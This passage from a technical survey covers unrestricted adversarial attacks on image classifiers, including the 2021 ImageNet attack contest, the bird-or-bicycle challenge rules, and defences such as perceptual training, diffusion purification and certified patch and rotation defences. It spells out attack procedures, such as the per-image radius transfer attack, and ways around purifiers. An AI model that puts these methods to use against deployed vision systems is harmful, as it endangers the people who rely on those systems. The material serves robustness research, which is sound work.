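Fazlija and colleagues tested whether images with more visible changes transfer better, and found almost no relationship within any attack. They ran four ordinary classifiers on the altered images and counted how many each image fooled. The rank correlation between this count and the human rating ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. The negative value means that DiffAttack's more obviously edited images transferred slightly better.

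The small number of ratings per image also weakens these correlations. Transfer varied little for some attacks, since 92% of the images with shifted hue and saturation fooled none of the four models. ACA, by contrast, transferred widely, with 53% of its images fooling all four. The result is better evidence against a strong link between visibility and transfer than against a modest one.

### Who and what the study left out

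The main experiments attacked only one model, and its robustness may have forced the attacks to make cruder changes than their designers intended. The participants were younger than the general population, with a median age of 29, and an unusually large share lived in South Africa. The researchers could not control which screens the participants used.

None of the six attacks was norm-bounded, so the study cannot show whether unrestricted attacks are more visible than pixel noise that fools the same model. It also had no combined-content attack. A pasted object would probably have scored badly, because the instructions gave adding an object to a photo as an example of editing. But a bad score would be little evidence about whether the attack works in practice, because captions and logos are obvious additions too, and people see them on harmless images every day.

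### Bird or bicycle?

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed an earlier contest in which the only task was to tell birds from bicycles. A defender would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker would then try to find a clear picture of one that the model labels as the other, and one such mistake would break the defence. The judges would not have to decide whether an image looked edited.

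*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers would have the model's code and parameters and could submit any picture. It mentions new photographs, 3D renderings, output from generative models and composites made in image-editing software, so combined-content examples were explicitly allowed. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules required a model to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived 90 days, and the other half to attackers.

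With no original image to supply the label, the contest relied on human judges. At least three would look at each picture, and it would count only if all of them agreed that:

- it definitely shows a bird or a bicycle, and definitely not both
- the object is real, not a toy, drawing or sculpture
- the object fills at least half of the picture
- nothing covers the object and the edge of the picture does not cut it off

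These rules settle most of the disputes about pasted content described earlier. Pasting a bicycle next to a bird would be invalid, because "bicycle" would then be a reasonable answer. Covering the bird's head with a sticker would also be invalid. Pasting a traffic light beside the bird would be allowed. So would making the bird bright red, which means Natural Color Fool's obvious recolouring would not have counted against it.

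A warm-up before the contest used three fixed attacks: ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, and rotations and shifts. Each model could skip a fifth of the images without lowering its score. The project's leaderboard, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists an undefended network that scored 100% on ordinary images but 1.6% under the ℓ∞ attack and 4.0% under the ℓ2 attack. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained model that scored 100% on every test.

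A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacks were not adapted to the defence. Brown and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless defence that completely stopped both noise attacks. It added random noise to the input and replaced the model's scores with 0s and 1s, which removed the information the attacks needed to find a direction. They planned the two-sided contest partly to expose defences of this kind.

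That contest appears never to have opened. According to a status note from April 2020, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and "preparing to launch" the full version. The project's files last changed on 17 September 2020, the date still shown in Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. The most permissive published contest for image attacks therefore produced a good set of rules but no results on whether any defence could withstand the attacks they allowed.

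### The 2021 ImageNet contest

Alibaba Security and Tsinghua University completed a contest for unrestricted attacks with $100,000 in prizes. Alibaba Security's *CVPR-2021 AIC Phase VI Track2* (2021) lists 1,559 teams. The organisers' report lists 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams, so most teams seem to have registered without submitting anything.

That report, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021), describes three stages with 5,000 images each. Contestants received the images and had to alter them to fool classifiers that they could not inspect. In the first two stages, a formula set the score:

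score = 100 × A × √(1 − min(F, 200)/200) × √(1 − 2(P − 0.2))

A is the success rate. F is a Fréchet distance between the altered and original image sets, meant to measure how natural the altered images look. P is the LPIPS distance from the originals, clipped to the range 0.2 to 0.7. With a success rate of 80%, an F of 50 and a P of 0.3, a team would score about 62. The LPIPS term was meant to stop contestants from submitting unrelated pictures that happened to fool the models.

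In the final stage, the organisers ran the selected teams' programs on 5,000 private images and gave the successful results to human judges. Five people compared each image with its original. If most of them thought that the meaning had changed, the image scored nothing. Otherwise it earned its average quality rating out of 5, divided by 5, so a perfect entry would have scored 5,000. (The published list numbers the best quality level 1 and the worst 5, but the formula only makes sense the other way round.)

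The winning team, AdvRandom, had a score of 2,210 and an average quality of 2.85, which together imply that it fooled the models on about 78% of the images. The fourth-placed team, Advers, fooled them more often, on 95.5% of the images, but its average quality works out at about 1.9. Even the winner's average was slightly below the middle level, which the organisers describe as "so so".

The judges' ranking differed from the formula's here too. GoodAdv, the eventual runner-up, had a lower second-stage score under the formula than three of the other four teams in the final top five. Its image-quality score was lower than that of Advers, yet the organisers attribute its second place to the good visual quality of most of its images. The two stages used different images, but the result fits SCOOTER's finding that automatic scores are poor substitutes for human judgement.

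### A winning attack with a norm bound

The rules allowed any change that kept the picture's meaning, but the winner stayed inside an ℓ∞ ball. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, explain the idea behind their entry. A fixed budget large enough for the hardest images adds needless noise to the easy ones, so they chose a separate budget for each image:

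1. Divide the available networks into a training group and a validation group. The contest entry had eight networks in each.
2. Attack the training group within a radius of 4/255, using momentum and random resizing to improve transfer.
3. Show the result to the validation group. If its probability for the correct class is below 0.01, stop.
4. Otherwise, raise the radius to the next value on the list (6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64, all out of 255) and repeat.

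The validation group stands in for the unknown target and screens out noise that fools only the networks used to build it. The method works best when the two groups differ, because similar groups would make the attack stop too early.

In later tests with a maximum radius of 20/255, choosing a separate radius for each image raised the rate of transfer to another network from 63.9% to 69.4%, while typical radii fell from about 9/255 to 7/255. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Liu and colleagues used results on the target network to choose the stopping threshold. They acknowledge that some of the noise was visible.

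Most of the other leading entries stayed close to the original pixel values as well:

| Place | Method | Largest possible change to a pixel value | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ℓ∞ transfer attack, radius chosen per image | 64/255 | 2,210 |
| 2 | Strengthening and weakening spatial frequencies | No stated limit | 2,114 |
| 3 | Transfer attack with penalties on LPIPS and squared error | About 17/255 | 1,861 |
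| 4 | ℓ∞ transfer attack, averaged over random changes | 32/255 | 1,816 |
| 5 | ℓ∞ transfer attack with resizing and rotation | 16/255 | 1,805 |

The third team described its changes as unrestricted and set no explicit ℓ∞ budget. But it took 45 steps of 0.36 and five of 0.072 on a scale of 0 to 255, so no pixel value could change by more than about 16.6. Its images had to stay closer to the originals in ℓ∞ distance than the winner's did.

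The scoring encouraged this because both the LPIPS term and the side-by-side judging favoured images that resembled the original. A large but natural-looking change of colour could therefore lose points. Advers tried many kinds of attack in the first stage and settled on ℓ∞ noise because it got a higher machine score. Norm-bounded attacks did well in this contest, but the results don't show that they would win under the bird-or-bicycle rules, where resemblance to an original would earn no points.

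The 2021 contest was unrestricted only in what its rules allowed, not in how the winning attack worked. Fazlija and colleagues class the winning entry as a restricted attack because it explicitly limits changes to the pixels. It chooses a radius for each image, but every result is still inside a ball of radius 64/255. That radius is 16 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, so testing a defence only at the usual budget gives no assurance against this attack.

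Classifying attacks by method could put two attacks that produce the same image in different categories. The third-placed entry would seem to count as unrestricted because it sets no pixel limit, even though its images stay within a much smaller distance of the original images than the winner's do. Reporting the measured change under several distances, whatever the method, would help a defender more than the label does.

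Liu and colleagues also built a version of their attack without a pixel limit. It passes the image through an encoder, multiplies the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel by adjustable factors, and decodes the result. This mostly changes the image's colour and texture. Each factor must lie between 1/3.5 and 3.5, so a channel mean of 2 can become anything from about 0.57 to 7. The method searches for these factors with an ordinary ℓ∞ attack on their logarithms, so it still has a norm bound, but on features instead of pixels.

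For some targets, the attack's effect depended heavily on what the norm limited. An adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 classified 80.3% of unaltered images correctly, 78.7% after the ℓ∞ version of the attack and 47.8% after the feature version. The ℓ∞ version did more damage to an EfficientNet without adversarial training, reducing its accuracy to 81.3%, compared with 86.0% after the feature version.

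Fazlija and colleagues later ran a seventh study on the feature version. That version's images got an average rating of −0.52, almost the same as AdvPP's, and also failed the equivalence test. The attack fooled their adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 3.6% of the photographs, far less often than the results of Liu and colleagues would suggest. The choice of photographs probably explains part of the difference, because SCOOTER uses those that the model classifies most confidently.

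## Defences: experiments and proofs

The network in the SCOOTER study had been adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes, yet Natural Color Fool fooled it on 92.2% of the photographs. The training had covered faint noise, but the attack recoloured whole regions. A defender can respond by training on other kinds of change or by cleaning images before they reach the classifier, and can test by experiment how well this works. For a few kinds of change, such as rotations and small patches, a defender can also prove that no attack of that kind will succeed on a given image.

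### Training on a different set

Adversarial training does not require a norm ball. With S(x) as the set of permitted inputs, the problem becomes:

minimise over the parameters θ the average of [ max L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in S(x) ]

Errors outside S(x) do not affect this loss, so a network can achieve a low training loss and still misclassify inputs there. For example, a noticeably rotated image is usually far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and training inside the ball does not prepare the network for it.

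Laidlaw and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on one type of attack each and tested them on four. The deformation attack was stAdv, and the recolouring attack was a method called ReColorAdv. The networks classified this share of the attacked images correctly:

| Attack used in training | ℓ∞ noise, 8/255 | ℓ2 noise, 1 | Deformation | Recolouring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
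| ℓ∞ noise | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% |
| ℓ2 noise | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Deformation | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| Recolouring | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |

Training on deformations gave almost no protection against noise, and training on noise gave little against deformations. Training on noise did help against recolouring, perhaps because ReColorAdv changes each colour only slightly. A much larger norm ball would include the deformations too, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect training on it to produce a poor classifier.

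### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test of this kind in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class part of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks at one strength. Of the four new attacks, two add optimised fog or snow, one overlays striped Gabor noise, and one changes the numbers a JPEG file stores in place of pixels.

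An accuracy of 40% may be good against a strong attack and poor against a weak one. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each network with networks trained for the attack in question:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

If a network's six accuracies add up to 150 percentage points and the best accuracies add up to 300, its score is 50. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks: the four new ones, a smoothed deformation, and noise limited by the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. No network in the table trained on any of these six attacks.

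| Training | Accuracy on benign images | Score against ℓ∞ noise | Average score on the six other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255, and ℓ2, 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score against ℓ∞ noise but lowered the average on the other attacks. A test that used only ℓ∞ noise would therefore favour the network that is worse on average against the other attacks. Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise took twice as much computation as training on ℓ2 noise alone and raised the average by only 0.2 points. Training directly on an attack usually gave a score above 80 against it, so even the best networks in the table are far behind networks trained on the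 attack they face.

The attackers had full access to each network and took 200 gradient steps, but they had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. This is harder than causing any error, so the networks would probably do worse against an untargeted attacker. Testing several attack strengths also matters, because one ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist small deformations well but failed on larger ones.

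Training without adversarial examples gave some protection. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, raised a ResNet-50's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on benign images.

The paper's later version, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), keeps the original date but covers models released as late as 2023. It has 18 new attacks, all of the form x′ = A(x, δ) with a norm limit on δ. In the snow attack, for instance, δ controls the brightness of individual flakes. The main score averages a model's accuracy under eight of the attacks at medium strength. People still labelled 91.2% of these attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of unaltered images, so most of the models' errors are on images that people can still recognise.

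An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, one adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations scored 10.0%, and one trained on ℓ2 perturbations scored 13.9%. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, scored 19.2%, even though ℓ∞ noise of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. A network can evidently gain some robustness to other changes without being robust to ℓ∞ noise of that size.

DINOv2, a large model that learned its features from unlabelled images, had the highest score, 27.7%, but that figure may be too high. Under projected gradient descent, its accuracy was 16.7% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. Accuracy hardly fell as the budget quadrupled, so the search for attacks was probably failing. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to stronger attacks from AutoAttack, accuracy fell to zero at every budget. The eight attacks behind the main score also use projected gradient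 descent, so better searches might lower that score too.

One of the new attacks, Mix, comes close to a combined-content example. It blends the image with one from another class, using gradients to choose the blend weight at each pixel and a filter to keep neighbouring weights similar. But it is one of eleven extra attacks that do not count towards the main score, so the benchmark's rankings do not reflect resistance to blended content.

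### Training on several attacks together

Laidlaw and colleagues compared three ways to train on several attacks. The defender can pick one attack at random for each training step, average the losses from all of them, or use only the attack with the highest loss. The last two multiply the training time by the number of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with random choice still classified 0.7% of images correctly under all four attacks in the first table, compared with 14.7% for averaging and 21.4% for the highest loss.

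These networks were tested on the same attacks they were trained on. Kaufmann and colleagues instead used attacks not seen in training to test Meta Noise Generation, which trains a second network to produce useful training noise for several norms. It averaged 51.1% on their CIFAR-10 benchmark, against 39.8% for ordinary ℓ∞ training. Combining ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, a method for altering training images, raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1%. Both results suggest that varied training helps, much as varied examples protected malware detectors better than repetitive ones.

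### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norm ball with all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed it partly because attacks that look equally strong to people have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓp ones. A single LPIPS budget can therefore cover several kinds of attack without being far too large for some of them. Each training step works as follows:

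1. Take some labelled images and compute the features φ(x) that LPIPS compares.
2. Use gradients to alter each image so as to raise (highest wrong logit − correct logit) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ − ε).
3. Update the classifier to lower its loss on the altered images, with their correct labels.

The penalty in step 2 is zero while the image stays within the budget ε. If ε is 0.5 and λ is 10, an image at a distance of 0.6 has a penalty of 1. The full version of this attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, adjusts λ for each image and then moves the image back inside the budget. The training version does neither, to save time, so some training images exceed the budget.

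The features used to compute LPIPS distance can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the classifier being trained. If they come from the classifier, the distance changes as the classifier learns. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS tracks human perception better than ℓ2 does even when the network is untrained, so the adversarial examples used to train the classifier should be reasonable from the start.

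The table gives accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. "All five" is the share of images that a network classified correctly under all five attacks: ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, changes to JPEG values, deformation and recolouring.

| Training | Benign images | ℓ∞ noise | Deformation | All five | Full perceptual attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
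| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, classifier's own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 39.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the best score on all five attacks, although the model had not been trained on any of them. It was not the best defence against ℓ∞ noise, and it reduced accuracy on benign images about as much as ℓ2 training did.

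The last column is the adaptive test, because its attack searches the kind of perceptual set that the defence was trained on. Accuracy fell to 2.4% or lower, so resistance to five familiar attacks did not extend to the rest of that set. Laidlaw and colleagues say the differences between the attacked images and the originals are still imperceptible.

Perceptual training also had a smaller advantage in a later comparison. In the original tests, its accuracy averaged 46.4% on attacks absent from training, compared with 31.5% for ℓ2 training. Kaufmann and colleagues used other attacks in their benchmark, where perceptual training reached 26.2% and the best of their own ℓ2-trained networks, with a budget of 18.8, reached 25.0%. Adding a penalty for variation in the network's high-level features raised perceptual training to 29.5%.

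These figures do not apply to copy/paste attacks, because a plainly visible patch is outside the perceptual threat model by definition and the tests included no patches.

### Training on generated images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on benign images, but Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues found a case where accuracy rose (*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They made their training examples with StyleGAN, a generator with separate variables for style and fine detail. The style variables set the viewpoint, furniture and colours in a picture of a bedroom, for example. The attack changes either the style or the detail variables slightly, in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for its least likely class, and usually needs two to ten steps.

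Training on adversarial images generated with StyleGAN improved accuracy on benign images, while training on norm-bounded noise reduced it. The quality of the generator seems to matter. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained on examples made with the older method of Song and colleagues. They judged these examples less realistic, and training on them reduced accuracy on benign images. StyleGAN's examples probably act as extra, difficult training photographs. Using them avoids the drop in benign accuracy seen with norm-bounded noise, but higher benign accuracy is not evidence of robustness to attack.

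### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change from the image without modifying the classifier. A simple purifier blurs or compresses the image. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the image, using the noising formula given earlier, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

If ᾱₜ in that formula is 0.9, the result is about 0.95 times the image plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so an attacker's change of 4/255 becomes about 0.03, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The model then restores what photographs normally contain, which does not include the attacker's faint pattern.

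A pasted traffic light, by contrast, keeps its outline and colours visible through the same noise. Many of the model's training photographs contain traffic lights, so the model is likely to restore it. More noise would eventually erase the traffic light, but it would also erase a bee of the same size. A new colour scheme also survives because it covers large areas, over which random noise averages out. Simple filters show the same pattern. In tests by Bhattad and colleagues, JPEG compression undid most noise attacks but was much less effective against their colour attack.

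Purification has problems even with small noise. Attacking a diffusion purifier directly often runs into the same memory problem as the diffusion attacks described earlier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoided this by attacking one cheaper purifier and reusing the images on eight others. The eight included a mean filter, JPEG compression and several diffusion purifiers. Purifiers that add random noise give a different result each time, so the attack averages the loss over K runs:

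maximise over x′ in the ball the average of L(F(x′; ωₖ), y) for k = 1 to K

F is the surrogate purifier followed by the classifier, and ωₖ is the randomness in run k. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the images fooled the other systems 80.4% of the time on average. The attack is adaptive in that it accounts for purification, but it uses no information about the target purifier.

All the systems shared one classifier, which the attacker knew, so the result shows that hiding the purifier adds little security, not that an attacker could fool a completely unknown system. Switching at random between purifiers would not help much either if they all fail on the same images. Images built on a weak purifier transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion purifiers, so the choice of surrogate mattered.

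Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found shared weaknesses among adversarially trained classifiers, even those with different architectures, and among hardened image encoders for vision-language models. They deliberately used a small perturbation budget, because noise at 16/255, the budget in a similar experiment by Awad and colleagues, can cause errors just by degrading the picture. Such errors look like transfer but do not require the models to share a weakness. The new study stays inside the ℓ∞ ball throughout, where purification should work best.

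### Patches in front of a robot

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, tried to protect two such models from adversarial patches without retraining them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched a patch on and off during a simulated task and found a feature whose activity followed the patch.

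A simple classifier reads the model's activations and estimates whether a patch is present. If it detects one, the defence changes each activation vector h to:

h′ = h − λ · z · d

Here z is the strength of the patch feature, d is its direction, and λ sets how much of it to remove. The detector caught 82% to 85% of the patched moments and raised a false alarm on fewer than 1% of the others. The table shows how often the robot completed its task in 500 simulated attempts:

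| Model and condition | No defence | Detect, then suppress | Always suppress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, no patch | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| π0.5, patch shown 3 times | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| π0.5, patch shown 10 times | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| SmolVLA, no patch | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% |
| SmolVLA, patch shown 3 times | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| SmolVLA, patch shown 10 times | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

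Even with the largest gain, which raised the success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%, the robot still fails about two-thirds of the time. Gains of one or two points could easily be chance. With π0.5 and ten appearances, a perfect detector gave 29.2%, less than the imperfect one, which suggests that results vary randomly by at least a few points. On SmolVLA, the defence lowered the success rate without a patch by more than it raised the rate with one.

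Horiba and colleagues optimised one patch for each undefended model and did not report an attack that also tries to evade the detector. They leave unfamiliar attacks and physical robots to future work. A natural object pasted into the camera image might not activate the patch feature, because that feature came from an optimised pattern.

### Proofs for rotations and colours

A certified defence proves that no attack in S(x) can succeed, so there is no need to search for the worst one. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the defence labels correctly and for which it is proven that no permitted change can alter the label. Accuracy under attack can be higher than this but not lower, however much the attacker knows about the defence.

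Randomised smoothing is a common way to prove that a classifier is robust. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. The original method adds random noise to the pixels and gives a guarantee for small ℓ2 changes, which does not help against rotations. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead randomises the transformation itself, for example by shifting the brightness of each copy by a different amount.

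Suppose the brightness shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The most frequent label has a share of at least p_A, and every other label has a share of at most p_B. The answer then stays the same for any brightness shift α with:

|α| ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.2 and the shares are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for all other labels combined, the limit is 0.1 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.26. An attacker who brightens the image by α shifts the whole bell curve by α. If α is small, the old and new curves overlap enough that the share of "cat" cannot fall below one half. The defender estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds at a stated confidence level.

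The argument requires that two shifts applied in a row equal a single shift of the same kind. This holds for brightness as long as no value goes past black or white. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable, and they include contrast changes, Gaussian blur and translation in this group. Rotation is not resolvable, because most rotated pixels land between the original pixel positions and the software has to average neighbouring values. Rotating by 10° and then by 5° therefore gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 15°.

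For rotation, TSS samples many closely spaced angles and calculates how far, in ℓ2 distance, an image rotated by any angle in between can be from the nearest sampled rotation. It then uses ordinary smoothing with pixel noise to guarantee the label across that distance. For example, if no image is more than 0.2 from the nearest sampled rotation, and smoothing guarantees the same correct label within 0.25 of every sampled rotation, the proof covers every angle in the range. Testing only a list of angles, as the rotation attacks described earlier do, cannot rule out an error between two of them.

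Li and colleagues certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for any rotation of up to 30° in either direction. The remaining images may or may not be vulnerable, because a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists. The researchers also ran adaptive attacks and reported that the defence held up well. Random brightness changes of up to 40%, a much weaker attack, lowered an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%, which shows the need for protection.

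### Two masks against one patch

A defender who knows where a patch is can remove its influence by covering it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, prove that a defender who doesn't know the location can do the same by covering parts of the image twice. Their method can be used with any image classifier, and a one-dimensional example shows how the method works.

For example, an attacker might be able to replace any two neighbouring pixels in an image six pixels long. The defender uses three masks, each three pixels wide, which cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6. Every two-pixel patch fits under at least one mask. In general, if the masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, which here is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

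Before any attack, the defender checks that the classifier labels the benign image "dog" under every pair of masks: AA, AB, AC, BB, BC and CC. A pair such as AA applies only one mask. If all six labels are correct, the image has "two-mask correctness".

Now the attacker puts a patch on pixels 1 and 2, which only mask A covers completely. PatchCleanser classifies the patched image as follows:

1. *Apply each mask alone.* Mask A hides the patch and gives "dog". The attacker may be able to control the answers under B and C, and makes both "cat".
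2. *Look for disagreement.* If all the answers matched, PatchCleanser would return that answer. Here "cat" has the majority and "dog" disagrees.
3. *Test the disagreeing answer.* Keep mask A in place and add each mask in turn. The patch stays hidden, so AA, AB and AC all give "dog". Because they agree, PatchCleanser returns "dog".

A cleverer attacker might try to make the wrong answer the minority one. Suppose the patch makes the classifier answer "cat" under mask B but "dog" under mask C. PatchCleanser tests "cat" by keeping B and adding each mask in turn. Adding mask A hides the patch, so the classifier answers "dog". Because the answers don't all agree, PatchCleanser rejects "cat". It has no other minority answer to test, so it returns the majority answer, "dog".

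The same reasoning rules out every wrong answer, whatever the patch contains. The first-round predictions cannot all be "cat", because mask A gives "dog". The predictions in a second round cannot all be "cat" either, because the round always includes a mask that hides the patch. "Cat" also cannot win as the majority answer, because "dog" would then be a disagreeing answer and would already have passed its test.

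On a 224 × 224 image, the standard version uses a 6 × 6 grid of 36 masks, so there are 666 single masks and pairs to check. Each mask has to be 64 × 64 to cover a 32 × 32 patch, which is 2% of the image. An image is therefore certified if the classifier recognises it even with any two of these squares missing, which can hide 16% of the picture.

| Defence | What the attacker may do | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
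| --- | --- | --- |
| TSS | Rotate the image by up to 30° either way | 30.4% |
| PatchCleanser | Replace one square of 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| PatchCleanser | Replace one square of 2% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser | Replace one square of 3% | 59.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Replace one square of 8% | 46.1% |
| PatchCleanser | Replace one square of 25% | 20.5% |
| PatchCleanser | Replace any one rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
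| PatchCleanser | Replace two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

(The last two rows come from a sample of 500 images.)

Protecting against a patch covering 2% of the image lowered accuracy on benign images only slightly, from 84.8% to 83.9%. The defence is slower, however, taking about 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. The defender also has to estimate the largest possible patch in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real one is bigger. Xiang and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks because the proof covers every attack within the assumed patch size.

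The guarantee holds whatever the patch contains, so it also applies to copy/paste attacks. SNAFUE's natural patches cover about 15% of the image, between the 8% and 25% rows of the table, so the certified accuracy for patches of that size should be between 20.5% and 46.1%. Actual accuracy could be much higher, since most natural patches do not change the label. One could measure it by running SNAFUE against PatchCleanser.

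### Later work on patches

The classifier has to tolerate missing pieces, so training it on partly covered images helps. *PatchCleanser* blanks out random squares during training, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) looks for better ways to train the classifier. *PatchCURE* (2023) saves time by masking a layer inside the network instead of the image, so the earlier layers do not have to run again for every mask. *CertMask* (2025) aims to choose masks with provably optimal coverage.

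Two extensions deal with pictures that show more than one object, as copy/paste examples often do. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts the two-mask method to classifiers that can give an image several labels. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the model's k most likely labels. Such a defence could succeed even if a picture of a whale with a baseball in it were labelled both "baseball" and "grey whale".

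Other defences certify detection, a weaker guarantee under which a patch may trigger an alarm but cannot change the label unnoticed. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% certified accuracy of this kind for a 2% patch on ImageNet with a vision transformer, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier methods. With a ResNet, the figures were 73.6% and 57.8%. The new method has an adjustable threshold, and reducing false alarms may also reduce certification. An attacker can also disable such a system by making it raise alarms constantly, which matters for a car with no driver to take over.

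All the certified accuracies above come from labelled test images. Once the system is in use, nobody knows the correct label of an incoming image, and the image may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues therefore do not claim a guarantee for individual images in use. *MRCert* (2026) tries to extend certification to these images by masking them after they arrive.

### Why no proof covers every recognisable image

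The proofs above work because the defender can describe S(x) exactly. A rotation is a single number within a known range, and a small set of masks covers every possible patch. Ideally, a certificate would cover every image that a person would label correctly. But no known formula describes all the pictures that people would call a bird, for example, so the defender cannot show that a proof covers all of them.

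Asking people does not solve this problem, because they can judge only a sample of images and a proof has to hold for all of them. A program that could reliably judge any image would solve it, but building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, as Tramèr and colleagues found for perceptual distances.

A defender could use a generator to define the set and prove something about every image it can produce. The guarantee would cover only those images, though, and some of them might show the wrong object. Poursaeed and colleagues' StyleGAN attack, like the earlier one by Song and colleagues, got past certified defences without contradicting their proofs.

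Separate certificates for two kinds of change do not cover the two combined. Suppose one proof covers every rotation of a photograph by up to 30° and another covers every patch covering 2% of the image. An attacker who rotates the photograph by 20° and then pastes in a patch produces an image that neither proof covers. TSS can certify some combinations of transformations, but each combination needs its own proof, and people can recognise a bird after far more kinds of change than anyone has listed.
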